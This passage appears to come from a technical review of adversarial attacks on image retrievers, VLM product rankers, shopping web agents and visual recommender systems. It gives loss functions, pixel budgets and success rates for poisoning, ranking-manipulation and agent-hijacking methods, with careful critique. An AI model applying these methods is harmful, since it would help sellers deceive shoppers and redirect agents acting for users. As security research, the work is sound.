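In the hardest test, the attacker knew neither the queries nor the collection. The team optimised pages for the Wikipedia queries and added them to ViDoRe's ten document collections. The table shows the direct method's success@5, in per cent, on five of these collections.

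| Collection | DSE, 1 image | DSE, 100 images | ColPali, 1 image | ColPali, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 69.2 | 89.4 | 20.2 | 52.3 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 52.8 | 85.2 | 36.6 | 68.8 |
| Pages about AI | 4.0 | 54.0 | 12.0 | 30.0 |
| Shift Project (French reports) | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| TAT-DQA (financial reports) | 0.06 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The same page reached the top five for 69% of queries in one collection but almost never in another. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that some collections differ too much from Wikipedia, for instance because they are in French. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since infographics don't look much like Wikipedia pages either. The scores of the correct pages may also matter, since a planted page easily outranks them when the retriever gives them low scores but rarely does when it matches them well.

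Evidence from text search supports this. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added more passages with correct answers to a collection of web questions, the success rate of one white-box attack fell from 64% to 15%.

### Why broad attacks leave visible damage

When the queries were known, slight changes were enough. Changing 0.5 to 1% of the pixels at each step, or a margin of 3%, put the page in the top five for every query. For the large set of unseen queries, no method worked well with changes this small. (These comparisons used a single starting page, Donald Trump's Wikipedia article.)

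The geometry of the embeddings suggests why. Suppose the best genuine page for each query has a similarity of 0.5. If the target queries are close together, with an average similarity of 0.95 to their centre, a planted page needs a similarity of only about 0.53 to that centre to match the genuine pages on average. If the queries are varied, with an average similarity of 0.55 to their centre, the planted page needs about 0.91. The broad attack therefore has to move the page's embedding almost to the centre, which takes larger or more widespread changes to the pixels.

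This hinders self-promotion more than sabotage. A saboteur doesn't need a clean page, and the main difficulty is knowing what people search for, as the results on unfamiliar collections show. Sellers need a clean page but usually target only a few valuable searches, where the attack can stay faint. The result on known queries therefore matters more for sellers than the 41.9%.

How visible the changes to an image must be also depends on the model. The hubs made by Zhang, Suya and colleagues matched many queries with faint changes, but they fooled older models that encode photos and texts separately, in a collection of only 5,000 photos.

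### Newer retrievers under a tight pixel budget

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, tested faint changes on both older and newer models. They attacked systems that retrieve page images and pass them to a VLM, which writes an answer. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The budget was 8/255, and the retrieval part of the attack minimised

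$$L_R=\sum_{q\in Q^-}s(q,\tilde x)-\sum_{q\in Q^+}s(q,\tilde x)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered page, $Q^+$ contains the queries to attract and $Q^-$ those to avoid. The second set keeps the page out of unrelated searches, where someone might notice it. Another term in the loss pushed the VLM towards an answer of the attacker's choice.

The table shows how often, in per cent, the planted page was retrieved from a collection of 1,000 pages about AI. The ranges cover attacks aimed at three VLMs.

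| Target | CLIP | ColPali | GME-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known query, first place | 100 | 40–60 | 60–80 |
| One known query, top 5 | 100 | 80–100 | 100 |
| Five related known queries, first place | 80–88 | 12–20 | 20–24 |
| Five related known queries, top 5 | 80–92 | 56–72 | 56–68 |
| Any query (tested on unseen ones), first place | 90–98 | 0 | 0 |
| Any query (tested on unseen ones), top 5 | 99–100 | 5–6 | 13–19 |

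The single-query results come from only five starting images, so each image accounts for 20 percentage points. On a second collection, made up of restaurants' sustainability reports, the single-query attack put the page first every time with all three retrievers.

The universal attack shows the clearest difference between old and new models. Shereen and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that CLIP puts all the queries in one region, away from the pages, so an attacker can move a page into that region. ColPali and GME mix queries and pages, which leaves no such region to target. ColPali's scoring rule also contributed to its resistance. When the team scored each query word by its average match over all patches instead of its best match, the universal attack's page ranked first 25% of the time, up from 0%.

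ColPali looks much safer here than in the work by Zhuang and colleagues, whose attack put a page first for 10% of unseen queries in a far larger collection. But that attack had no tight pixel budget, ran for 3,000 steps instead of 250, used about 30,000 training queries instead of 80, and didn't also have to influence an answer. The zero in the table is therefore good evidence that a faint universal attack on ColPali is difficult, but not that ColPali resists universal attacks in general.

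When the VLM received only the planted page, the white-box attacks usually made it output something close to the chosen answer. They were less reliable when they also had to fool ColPali.

### When the platform writes the caption

Many collections store each image with a text, and a retriever that uses both should be harder to fool by changing only the image. In *FAIRP* (November 2026), Ju, Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who can submit only images, which the system then captions itself. The collection has 481,782 records, and each query combines a photo with a question. The retriever adds the image embedding to the text embedding for both queries and records.

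The attack raises the similarity $s$ between the altered image alone and the complete query until it exceeds the best genuine record's score $b$ by a margin $\kappa$:

$$L_r=\max(0,\;b+\kappa-s)$$

The margin of 0.3 allows for the caption, which describes something irrelevant and so lowers the record's similarity to the query. Suppose the best genuine record scores 0.6, and the attack raises the image's similarity to the query to 0.9. If the caption's similarity to the query is 0.2, and the image and caption embeddings are at right angles and have length 1, the new record scores $(0.9+0.2)/\sqrt2\approx0.78$ and still ranks first.

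One other term keeps the picture looking natural, and another keeps the caption accurate. With the caption term, 90% of the altered images kept exactly the same caption, compared with 67.5% without it. A check that the caption fits the image would therefore find nothing wrong. Ju and colleagues did not limit how much each pixel could change, but their measurements imply a typical change of about 7 brightness levels out of 255, so most of the images should look fairly normal.

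The tests used the retrievers CLIP, SigLIP and UniIR, a version of CLIP trained for mixed queries. When each query had its own adversarial image, that image ranked first for 72 to 98% of queries, depending on the retriever. When the queries in a category shared their planted images, a planted image ranked first for 35 to 86%. The categories came from the same pool of queries as the test, so the shared-image result is weaker evidence about unseen queries than the results of Zhuang and colleagues. Unaltered images and images with random noise never reached the top three, which confirms that the optimisation caused the high rankings.

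Most of the successful attacks still worked when the question was reworded, but this was a limited test because the query photo, which supplied half of the query's embedding, stayed the same. Ordinary image processing didn't reliably remove the effect either. Of 100 successful cases, 98 still had a planted image in the top three after JPEG compression, and 79 did after the image was shrunk by a tenth and enlarged again.

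The weight the retriever gives to text matters more. The team added the same planted images, without recomputing them, to another collection whose queries were text only. At least one planted image reached the top three for 85 to 99% of queries when the retriever ignored captions, and for 18 to 27% when it gave images and captions equal weight. The high figures probably have the same cause as the earlier hubs. The attack had moved the images towards queries that were half text, which put them closer to any text query than an ordinary photo is. Relying more on captions reduces this risk, but in the original collection it also made the retriever miss more of the correct records.

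Among questions that the VLM could answer only with retrieval, the attack turned 78% of the correct answers into wrong ones when it targeted single queries and 52% when it targeted categories.

### Changing what a picture shows

An attacker can also work without gradients or any access to the retriever. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with an image that is already relevant and edit one detail. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, the attacker would take a photo of a rooster and change its feet. One model plans the edit, another makes it and a third checks the result.

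In a collection of 30,000 everyday photos, the edited image ranked first for 67% of questions with CLIP, 77% with SigLIP and 84% with Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B. It ranked well with all three retrievers because it still looked like the subject of the question. But the test collections held general photos, so an unedited picture of the same subject would probably have ranked just as well. The results show that an image can keep its rank despite a false detail, but they don't show that the edit raises its rank. In a shop, the method would help a seller misrepresent a product more than it would help the product outrank competing ones.

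### Attacks on unknown retrievers

All the main results above assume a white-box attacker, except those in *Vis-Poison*. Several of the teams also tested their images on a retriever that the attack had not used.

| Experiment | Retrievers used for the attack | Retriever tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Suya and colleagues, universal hub | Three, including OpenCLIP-ViT | ImageBind, which has the same core image encoder | First for 76.9% of queries |
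| Same | Three, including OpenCLIP-ViT | OpenCLIP-ResNet-50, a different architecture | First for 0.1% |
| Same, searching photos with photos | OpenCLIP-ViT | Pinecone's demonstration system, a private version of CLIP | First for 7.5%, top 5 for 31.7% |
| Shereen and colleagues, one query or all | One or several others | CLIP, ColPali or GME-2B | Top 5 for 0% |
| Ju and colleagues | A different one | CLIP, SigLIP or UniIR | Top 3 for 3% |

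The attacks transferred well only between closely related models. Using several models at once overcame this only when one of them was the target or shared the target's image encoder. Liang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Torre as also concluding that gradient-based attacks on these systems have limited success against unknown models.

The Pinecone experiment targeted an example application from a tutorial by Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings. The application searched only 200 bird photos. The result shows that an attacker can succeed without the exact model, but the collection was thousands of times smaller than a real shop's.

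Poor transfer between models therefore protects Pinterest's privately trained PinCLIP better than it protects JD.com's ranker, which uses a public image encoder. The layers JD.com trained on top of that encoder might still weaken an attack, but none of these experiments tested a public encoder with trained layers above it.

An attacker without a similar model can query the target model instead. Zhang, Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 requests to the embedding model for each hub. The resulting photos ranked first for only 0.7 to 5% of captions, but in the top ten for 15 to 23%. This attack needs similarity scores, which a shop's search page would not normally show.

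A simpler black-box method worked better for single queries. Shereen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a question and asked it to draw an image that the system would retrieve for that question. The images ranked first in 60 to 100% of cases, depending on the retriever, probably because they contained text about the question. Images from GPT-5 ranked first in 20 to 40%. In effect, the image generator had made a relevant page, which any retriever should rank highly. The average success rate fell to 1% for groups of five related questions and to zero for all questions.

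The transfer tests may still understate the risk from sellers, because they count only images that reach the top. In the failed transfers by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, the planted photo's median rank was about 600 or 760 out of 5,000, depending on the model, compared with 2,500 for a photo placed at random. The alteration moved an irrelevant photo far up the ranking, but not far enough for anyone to see it. A running shoe that already ranks 15th for "running shoes" would need to rise much less to reach the first few places, but none of these experiments measured whether a transferred attack could move it that far.

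## Experiments on models that rank or choose products from a list

Listwise rerankers and shopping agents process several competing products together, so an attacker can optimize directly for the final output, such as a numbered list with the target product at the top or a click on its picture. But the output also depends on the competing products, their order and the wording of the prompt, which a seller normally doesn't control.

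### Adding text to a description

*StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-only attack whose method later work on photos borrowed. It adds a passage to one product's description so that a language model puts the product first. The attacker asks the model itself to write a first draft that would promote the product, then revises the draft to lower a weighted sum of three penalties:

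$$E=50\,E_{\text{rank}}+E_{\text{fluency}}+5\,E_{\text{words}}$$

The main term, $E_{\text{rank}}$, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answer starts with "1." and the product's name. A probability of 1% gives 4.6, and a probability of 90% gives 0.1. $E_{\text{fluency}}$ is high if the passage is improbable as ordinary text, and $E_{\text{words}}$ penalises words that a filter might detect, such as "top" and "recommend".

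To get a gradient, the attack represents the passage as a table of scores, with one score for each vocabulary token at each position. At each of 2,000 steps, it shifts the scores to lower $E$ and adds random noise so that the search is less likely to get stuck. It then takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

In lists of ten products, where a randomly chosen target starts at rank 5.5 on average, StealthRank's passages moved targets to an average rank of 1.46 with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 2.10 with DeepSeek-7B and 2.50 with Vicuna-7B. In 183 comparisons, people strongly preferred these passages to those from an older attack, but the older attack produced mostly gibberish. StealthRank's passages could be hard to read too. One promoted a coffee machine with the words "the the is with a5-in grinder". When a later step replaced "a5" with "price", the machine, which had ranked first,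 no longer appeared in the answer.

Nimase and colleagues, two of whom also worked on StealthRank, generated passages with its published code and scored them in two tests. The first used StealthRank's own script. The second used a different prompt, followed the message format that Llama-3.1 expects, and shuffled each list into ten orders. On the lists of ten, the average gain with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 3.9 places in the first test to 0.3 in the second. The passages evidently depended on the exact conditions the attack had tuned them for, but several conditions changed at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

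Ordinary rewriting held up better than StealthRank under a prompt that neither method had seen. Asking GPT-4o-mini to improve the whole description gained the equivalent of 1.1 places in a list of ten. StealthRank, which uses a model's weights, gained 0.3, so access to the weights helped little without the prompt.

### Altering the photo as well

In January 2026, Du and colleagues extended the method to products with photos. In their attack, MGEO, a seller alters the photo of one product and adds text to its description, while the nine competing listings stay fixed. The seller has full access to the model and computes the changes using the same prompt as the test.

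The text part uses StealthRank's three penalties, with all the product photos included in the prompt. The photo part lowers

$$L=L_{\text{target}}+\lambda_s\sum_{i,j}\big[(\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j})^2\big]+\lambda_m\sum_{i,j,c}w_{i,j}\,|\delta_{i,j,c}|$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $c$ stands for the colour channel. $L_{\text{target}}$ falls as an answer with the target product in first place becomes more probable. The second term is a smoothness penalty. If one pixel gets brighter by 4 levels and its neighbour gets darker by 4, the pair adds 64 to the sum, but if both get brighter by 4, it adds nothing. The third term penalises the total size of the change. The weight $w$ is larger on the product than on the background, so the attack tends to put its changes in the background.

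The attack improves the text for a number of steps with the photo fixed, then improves the photo with the new text fixed, and repeats the cycle. Each can then be adjusted to changes in the other.

Du and colleagues tested this on Amazon products from ten categories, using lists of ten and making each product the target in turn. They compared it with having GPT-4o-mini write extra text and GPT-image-1-mini edit the photo, as an ordinary seller might. The table gives the average change in rank, which is negative when the product moves up. The column of sums is the text and photo effects added together.

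| Category | Text only | Photo only | Sum of the two | Both together | Ordinary rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby stroller | −0.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| Basketball | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| Chips | −0.9 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| Desk lamp | −2.2 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Juice | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −0.3 |
| Keyboard | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +0.2 |
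| Lipstick | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Mop | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Non-stick pan | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.6 | +0.5 |
| Yoga mat | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Average | −0.73 | −1.30 | −2.03 | −2.25 | −0.30 |

These figures come from the January version. Du and colleagues have since rewritten the abstract to present the attack as evidence about how VLMs use knowledge when they rank products. The new abstract still describes the joint attack as substantially stronger than the separate ones, but contains no numbers.

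The joint attack moved the average target from position 5.5 to 3.25. This is half of what a perfect attack would achieve on lists of ten, since moving every target to first place would give an average change of −4.5. The photo attack achieved 29% of that change and the text attack 16%. Du and colleagues call −4.5 the expected change under "random promotion", which could give the mistaken impression that MGEO did worse than chance.

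They attribute the weak text result to the importance of photos in the ranking. That may be right, but StealthRank's text method also gained very little on lists without photos when Nimase and colleagues changed the test conditions, so the method itself may be weaker than it first appeared.

The small effect of ordinary rewriting fits other evidence. In *E-GEO*, a simple instruction to make product descriptions sound authoritative lowered their rank by 1.40 places with GPT-5 and by 0.07 with Llama, each with a standard error of 0.06. An instruction to sound technical raised the rank by 0.22 with Llama and lowered it by 0.36 with GPT-5. But Du and colleagues' conclusion that better content doesn't improve rank is too strong. Their ordinary seller used two small commercial models and got no feedback on the ranking. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) also reports that visible but natural edits can more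 than double a photo's chance of winning a two-way comparison.

### Do the two changes reinforce each other?

The main claim for MGEO is synergy, meaning that the photo and text changes have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The average excess is only 0.22 places. Du and colleagues give no error estimates, but the variation across the ten categories, from 2.2 places for strollers to −2.1 for desk lamps, gives a rough standard error of 0.38. The average excess could therefore easily be chance. The joint attack beat the sum in four categories, matched it in two and fell short in four. Without strollers, the average excess is zero.

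Ranks are a poor scale for this test, though, because a product can't rise above first place. If each change alone would take a product from third place to first, the sum of their effects is four places, but the product can gain only two. These averages could therefore hide real synergy. The limit can't explain the result for desk lamps, where the text change alone did better than both changes together. Comparing the model's probabilities of putting the product first would have avoided most of the problem.

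The weaker claim, that a seller gains by altering both the photo and the text, has much better support. The joint attack beat the photo attack in all ten categories, by an average of 0.95 places (standard error about 0.26).

### Blemishes and side effects

Du and colleagues describe the altered photos as imperceptibly different, but they did not ask people whether they could see the changes. With no fixed pixel budget, the strength of the attack depended on the penalties:

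| Penalties used | Average rank change |
|---|---|
| Both, with a weight of 10 | −1.53 |
| Both, with a weight of 5 (main results) | −2.25 |
| Size only, with a weight of 5 | −2.31 |
| Smoothness only, with a weight of 5 | −2.72 |
| Neither | −2.29 |

Dropping the smoothness penalty barely changed the rank, while dropping the size penalty strengthened the attack but left obvious distortions. Dropping both penalties made the attack weaker again, probably because it had been trained to make the answer start with exactly "1." and the product's name. In the test, the model sometimes wrote an introductory sentence first, and the attack then failed.

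Results also varied widely between products. Some rose several places with faint changes, but one rose from tenth place to first only with obvious blemishes, which the team counts as a failure. The added text can also look odd. A basketball rose from third place to first with a description that included the phrase "Shipped fully inflated and game."

In Du and colleagues' mop example, the attack raised a competing product as well as the target. The model had ranked the target, a HoMettler product, ninth on the grounds that it was a set of pads, "not a complete mop". The seller describes it as a mop and bucket set, so the low rank may have been a mistake. After the attack it rose to fourth, but an O-Cedar flat mop, whose listing had not changed, rose from sixth to first. Both descriptions mention keeping clean and dirty water separate, so the attack may have increased the weight of that feature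 for every product that had it. The change could also be ordinary instability, since listwise rankings can change a lot for trivial reasons and Du and colleagues report no tests with the products in a different order.

These results come from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and from about a hundred targets with a single dishonest seller in each list. A real seller can look up rivals' listings but would rarely know the prompt, the order of the products or which ten had survived the first stage. Such a seller would probably get a smaller effect than −2.25 from this method, given how badly StealthRank's passages did under a new prompt.

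### Drawing a model's attention to one photo

A computer-use agent is a VLM that operates a browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, April 2026) describes PRAC, an attack on computer-use agents that shop for people. The agent starts from a blank browser page, goes to a mock shop and has to choose one of five products in a grid. The attacker may change each pixel value in one product photo by at most 8/255 of its full range, and knows the page layout but not the product's position or which other products will appear with it.

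The unknown position is a problem for the usual approach of making one particular answer more probable. If the agent's answer is a click at certain coordinates, the right coordinates change whenever the product moves. PRAC changes the model's attention instead. Whenever a VLM writes a token, it calculates weights that set how much information it takes from each earlier word and each part of the screenshot. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. PRAC adjusts the photo to raise

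$$\log\frac{\text{attention on the target photo}}{\text{attention on the whole screenshot}}$$

averaged over heads and output tokens. If the five photos shared all the attention equally, this would be log 0.2, or −1.6. If the target received 80%, it would be −0.2.

Seip and Hein took several steps to make one altered photo work on many pages:

1. They start with the photo in a single position, then average the gradient over all five.
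2. They keep the same rivals for a block of steps, then replace one of them.
3. They count only heads that take more than 5% of their attention from the screenshot, and only the output tokens that together account for half of the attention to it.
4. Of the candidate photos from the later part of the run, they keep the one that does best against rivals it has not met.

The next table shows how often the agent chose the target, in per cent. "Reasoning first" covers two settings in which the agent writes out its thinking before it acts. The direct attack works on the model's output, as MGEO does, with the same pixel budget.

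| Agent's model | Unaltered photo | PRAC, reasoning first | PRAC, action only | Direct attack, reasoning first | Direct attack, action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5–20.8 | 93.3–94.4 | 80.8 | 60.2–65.2 | 32.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9–23.3 | 78.8–82.5 | 78.1 | 56.6–62.4 | 56.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 17.3–20.2 | 96.5–97.7 | 98.9 | 78.7–82.0 | 81.7 |
| EvoCUA | 19.9–21.6 | 70.6–75.4 | 64.4 | 56.3–59.4 | 50.2 |

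Seip and Hein report an overall average of 83.7% for PRAC, compared with about 20% for unaltered photos. PRAC beat the direct attack with every model and setting, most clearly when Qwen3-VL gave only an action. Writing text on the photo, which anyone would notice, reached at most 55% with Qwen3-VL and barely affected Kimi-VL.

Some of these agents may not have been comparing the products. When Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL gave only an action, they chose the unaltered target 20% of the time with no spread, which is what would happen if a model always clicked the same position in the grid, whatever product was there. If so, the attack overrode a fixed preference for one position rather than a choice based on the products, though the seller would still benefit.

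PRAC's results look much stronger than MGEO's, even with a tighter pixel budget, but the two papers measure different things. PRAC counts first choices among five products on a page the team built, while MGEO's average covers every rank in a list of ten and doesn't show how often the target came first.

Preparing a photo requires the weights of a model, but not necessarily of the exact model that the agent uses. Seip and Hein report that the photos also work on fine-tuned versions of the attacked models, to which they assume only black-box access. This grey-box attack is realistic because companies often build agents by fine-tuning open models such as Qwen3-VL. In the same tests, two attacks that did not use the agent's own model family did no better than an unaltered photo. One, built on CLIP models, had success rates of 17 to 24%, and the other, also a black-box method, reached 12 to 20%.

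### Thumbnails and text against closed models

In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether altered photos can steer the choices of closed models. Their agent sees a results page with eight films or eight shop products, all of which fit the request, and picks one. The target is chosen at random, so the agent would pick it 12.5% of the time by chance.

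The attacker can't see inside the agent's model but knows the request and sees which item the agent picks. GPT-4.1 gradually rewrites the target item's description without changing its meaning, using the agent's choices as feedback. A seller could get this feedback by running the same agent on a copy of the page.

For the thumbnail, the attack uses 19 public image-text models, most of them versions of CLIP or SigLIP, with a random 12 at each step. Within a budget of 8/255, it raises

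$$\|f(x+\delta)-t_{\text{bad}}\|-\|f(x+\delta)-t_{\text{good}}\|$$

where $f(x+\delta)$ is the embedding of the altered photo, and $t_{\text{good}}$ and $t_{\text{bad}}$ are the embeddings of two phrases. Phrases such as "Best" plus the product category for the first and "Skip this" for the second worked best. The attack averages the gradient over random crops of the photo, so that the changes survive when the agent's software resizes it.

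The table shows how often, in per cent, the agent picked the target over 100 rounds.

| Agent's model | Films, text only | Films, text and photo | Shopping, text only | Shopping, text and photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59 | 59 | 67 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53 | 56 | 61 | 62 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 26 | 32 | 33 | 41 |
| Pixtral-Large | 38 | 40 | 17 | 21 |

Changing the text accounted for most of the effect. Altering the thumbnail as well added 3.5 points on average, with a standard error of about 2.4 if the rounds were independent. The average gain was just 2 points for the two GPT models, although Jiang and colleagues claim that combining text and image changes is significantly more powerful. The gain was 7 points for Qwen-2.5-VL, but the tests on that model were not entirely black-box, because the team had used full access to a model from the same family to find effective phrases.

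The team also tried altering only the photo, moving it towards a feature that many shoppers search for, such as "marble table". The share of rounds in which GPT-4.1 chose the target rose from 11.8% to 18.8%, and for Qwen-2.5-VL it rose from 6.5% to 25.3%. If these rates come from about 100 rounds each, as in the main test, the increase for GPT-4.1 could be due to chance, but the increase for Qwen-2.5-VL is far too large to be.

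In a separate test, photo attacks within the same perturbation budget did work on a closed model, getting GPT-4o to mistake one object for another, such as an apple for an orange, in 65.8% of cases. The attack transferred far better than those between retrievers in earlier experiments, probably because it drew on many more models at once. An altered photo can evidently change what a model recognises without much affecting which product it picks. In a shop, the model would also see the description and price, which could contradict the photo.

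A cruder text attack, which describes the product as the best, did almost as well in some cases. With GPT-4.1 on the shopping pages, it reached 70%, compared with 71% for the combined attack. The subtler edits are harder to spot, though. When Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that one of the eight items was manipulated and asked which, it identified the crude description 98% of the time and the combined attack 26% of the time. The rate was 18.5% for the subtler text edits alone and 20% for the photo edits alone, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

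### From the model's answer to the click

An attack can fail when the agent's software turns the model's answer into a browser action. Many agents number the items on a page, and the model replies with something like "Click [21]". The same product may be number 21 on one page and number 8 on the next, so a photo that always makes the model answer "21" will often lead the agent to click a rival product.

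Once uploaded, a photo can't adapt to the page on which it appears. Han, Li and colleagues address this in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (October 2026). To prepare a photo, they generate many versions of a results page, with the target in different product slots and different listings around it, and work out the target's number on each. The attack then concentrates on the few tokens of the answer that the software uses.

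Han and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the browser acts on the attacker's item. By that measure, their photos succeeded 91.9% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack they tested. The 91.9% average covers 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site, including bookings and hiring as well as shopping, so the rate for products alone may differ. Chameleon, one of the earlier attacks, also did poorly in the PRAC experiments, reaching 24 to 41% against a baseline of about 20%.

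Preparing the altered photos requires the agent's code and the weights of an open model. The photos also worked on VLMs that were not used to prepare them, which makes this attack a greater concern than MGEO for shops whose customers buy through agents.

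## Experiments on recommender systems

People who open a shop's home page haven't typed a query, so a recommender ranks products by what each person has clicked on or bought before. A seller therefore can't alter a photo to match a query such as "best budget smartphone". The photo has to appeal to many people with different tastes, and editing it can't change the years of clicks that competing products have built up.

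### Where the photo enters the score

He and McAuley (2015), in *VBPR*, added product photos to a standard recommender that had learned only from past behaviour. Many later attacks target their model, VBPR (Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking), which gives item $i$ this score for user $u$:

$$\hat x_{u,i}=\alpha+\beta_u+\beta_i+\gamma_u\cdot\gamma_i+\theta_u\cdot(Ef_i)+\beta'\cdot f_i$$

The seller's photo affects the score only through $f_i$, a list of 4,096 numbers that a pretrained image network computes from it. The matrix $E$ condenses them into a few numbers that describe the item's style, and $\theta_u$ records how much user $u$ likes each aspect of style. The last term measures how much the photo appeals to users in general. The other terms come from users' behaviour, with $\beta_i$ reflecting the item's popularity and $\gamma_u\cdot\gamma_i$ measuring how well the item fits the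 user's past choices. The terms $\alpha$ and $\beta_u$ are the same for every item in a user's list, so they don't affect the order.

If an altered photo changes the features by $\Delta f$, the score changes by

$$(E^{\top}\theta_u+\beta')\cdot\Delta f$$

For a single user, the attacker only has to move the features in one direction. But $\theta_u$ differs between users, so a change that raises an item's score for one user may lower it for another.

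### Why new products are most exposed

This expression is the same for every product, so a given change in the features adds as much to an old product's score as to a new one's. But if a shoe has been on sale for a year and hardly anyone has bought it, a low $\beta_i$ can keep its score low even if its photo scores well. A shoe listed this morning has no sales history, which recommender researchers call the cold-start problem.

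He and McAuley found that photos helped more with cold items, those with fewer than five interactions in the training data, than with items overall. They measured how often the model scored an item the user had chosen above one the user had not, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On Amazon's women's clothing, adding photos raised this rate from 70.2% to 78.3% for all items and from 52.8% to 68.1% for cold items. Cold items made up about 60% of the test cases on the clothing data and 80% on Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site where many items sell only once.

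Attackers also have an advantage when a product is new. *Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) points out that a platform could stop sellers from changing a photo once a product starts to collect clicks, but sellers must still upload a first photo. Platforms insert new products into people's lists so that these products can start collecting clicks. If an altered photo gets a new product a good position, the product may earn real clicks, which would keep its score up later.

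### Attacks on photos in 2021

Researchers had already altered product photos to make a recommender's image network mistake a rarely recommended kind of product for a popular one, an approach that Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, describe in their review of earlier work. This changes the ranking only indirectly. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) credits Liu and Larson with the first attack on the ranking itself. They tested three versions, which need different amounts of knowledge:

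- **Insider attack:** The attacker knows the vectors that the system has learned for its users, and alters the photo to raise the total predicted preference across all of them. In VBPR, this means moving the features towards the taste of the average user.
- **Expert attack:** The attacker knows only the image network, which is often public. The attack picks a product that sells well, called the hook, and alters the photo until its features resemble the hook's.
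- **Semantic attack:** The attacker knows neither the user vectors nor the image network, but can identify a popular product to use as the hook.

In their tests, an ordinary recommender first chose a shortlist for each user. The team then added a new product, and a recommender that uses photos ranked the expanded list. The new product therefore had to outrank products already chosen for that user. In one example, the insider attack moved a new men's shoe much higher in a user's list with a perturbation limit of 32/255, four times the common limit of 8/255. Neither image compression nor an existing form of adversarial training removed the threat.

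The VBPR formula suggests a limit to the expert attack, because even a perfect imitation of a best-seller's photo copies only $f_i$, not the clicks behind $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence for this. When a product's photo was replaced with that of the most popular product in its category, the product rose by thousands of places on average but almost never reached the top of anyone's list.

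### Learning a user's taste by uploading photos

Cohen and colleagues call their main attack black-box, but it is grey-box in the terms used here, because the attacker knows the image network and not the rest of the recommender. The attack splits the gradient of the score $s$ into two parts:

$$\nabla_{\text{pixels}}\,s=J^{\top}g$$

The matrix $J$ describes how each pixel affects each feature, and the attacker can compute it from the public network. The vector $g$ describes how each feature affects the score, and in VBPR it equals $E^{\top}\theta_u+\beta'$. To estimate $g$, the attacker uploads slightly different versions of the photo, records how each one changes the score, and looks for the direction that best fits these changes. If the site shows only rankings, the attacker uses $1-r/N$ in place of the score, where $r$ is the product's rank among $N$ products.

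An exact solution requires 2,048 versions of the photo per step, one per feature. Using 16 to 64 versions worked much better, because the exact solution overfitted to one random set of photos and did not raise the product's ranking at all.

To attack a particular user, the attacker opens an account and copies that user's history. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen product reached the user's top 20 in VBPR after the attack. Each percentage is based on 100 user-product pairs. The attack took 20 steps, each changing a pixel value by at most one brightness level.

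| What the attacker sees | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 91 | 60 |
| Scores | 58 | 27 |
| The full ranking | 53 | 27 |
| The top 1% of the ranking | 23 | 50 |

The electronics results are the more worrying ones. Photos improved the recommender's accuracy by only 2% there, compared with 23% for clothing, yet attackers could still use them to promote random products. A platform can't assume that photos are a harmless extra just because they add little to accuracy. (It is odd that attackers did better on electronics when they saw only the top 1% of the ranking. The method for that case uses additional fake accounts, which may have helped.)

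Reaching the whole population was much harder. The team first tried to raise the product's score for 200 invented users in turn, but each step that raised it for one user lowered it for many others. They then focused on users who already gave the product a fairly high score. An attacker who could see only the top 1% of rankings got a clothing product into the top 20 for about 1.6% of all users, compared with 0.004% for the average product in that catalogue of 455,412.

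The number of uploads makes the attack impractical on many sites. With 32 versions of the photo per step, promoting one product to one user required changing the photo 640 times and checking the new ranking after each change. If a shop updated its rankings once a day, testing these changes one at a time would take 21 months, and the shop could easily notice a seller who kept changing the same photo.

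### Using real shoppers' histories to guide the edit

*AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses real shopping histories to guide changes to a product photo, without adding fake users or false clicks. The attacker doesn't know the recommender but can see the histories of 10% of its users and photos of the products they chose. The attack uses this data to build vectors that represent users' tastes. A small network turns a taste vector into a change to an image generator's compressed form of the product photo, and the generator then produces a new photo. Training rewards photos that look like the original but match the users' tastes.

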